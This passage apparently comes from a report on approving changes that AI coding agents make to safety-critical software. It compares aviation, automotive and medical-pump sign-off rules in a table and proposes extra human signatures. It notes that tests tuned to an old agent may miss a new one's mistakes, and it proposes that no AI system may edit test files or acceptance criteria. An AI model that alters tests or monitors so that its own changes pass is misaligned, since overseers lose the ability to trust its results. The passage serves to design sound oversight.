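Approval of the gate should also expire. In aviation, a qualified tool can keep its qualification if neither the tool nor its use has changed. If the tool's operating environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must requalify the affected parts. Zietsman stresses that the applicant bears the burden of proof. A company could apply the same rule when it replaces its coding agent, because tests that caught the old agent's typical mistakes may not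 catch the new one's.

### Who should sign for each class of change

Current rules require many of the necessary signatures. In the middle column below, the car entries apply if the company follows ISO 26262, which is voluntary, and the aircraft entries apply to level A software under DO-178C. No regulator has made the arrangements in the right-hand column a general requirement.

| Class of change | Required now | Only proposed |
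|---|---|---|
| Parameter edit within a tested range | Aircraft: independent reviewer, then the company if the change is minor. Car at ASIL D: independent assessor and release signatory. Pump: manufacturer, if a plan covers the edit or it is not significant | One person signs for the whole range, and an engineer reads a random sample of edits |
| Other code edit | Aircraft: independent reviewer, plus the regulator or its delegate if the change is major. Car at ASIL D: assessor and release signatory, plus the type-approval authority where the approval is affected. Pump: FDA, if the change is significant and no plan covers it | An engineer who knows the product reads the whole edit, within a cap on reviewing hours |
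| Retrained model, frozen before use | Aircraft: regulator, case by case. Car: as for other code edits. Pump: manufacturer within a plan, otherwise FDA if the change is significant | Somebody outside the training team also signs for the test data |
| Adaptation in service | Aircraft: EASA does not currently permit learning in operation. Car: no specific signature. Pump: FDA, if it accepts a plan for automatic changes | An independent engineer signs for the adaptation rule, its range and the fallback |
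| Requirements or hazard analysis | Aircraft: safety engineer, plus the regulator or its delegate for a major change. Car: reviewer from an independent department. Pump: manufacturer, plus FDA for a significant change outside a plan | The signatory confirms in writing that they have seen every change since the last analysis |
| Tests and acceptance criteria | Aircraft: independent reviewer of the tests. Car at ASIL D: assessor. Pump: FDA for criteria in an authorised plan | Two people sign, one from outside the project, and no AI system can edit the files |
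| Run-time monitor | The same people as for other software at its assurance level | The same two people as for tests |
| Approval process | Aircraft: regulator, for significant changes to an approved organisation's procedures. Car: type-approval authority, when it certifies the update system, but nobody outside the company in the United States. Pump: manufacturer, subject to FDA inspection | A senior safety manager whom the project cannot overrule |
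| Release to the first units | The company's release signatory | The signatory sets the size and length of the trial, and the results that would stop it, in advance |
| Expansion to the fleet | No separate signature, because the original release covers it | A second person signs after examining the results from the first units |
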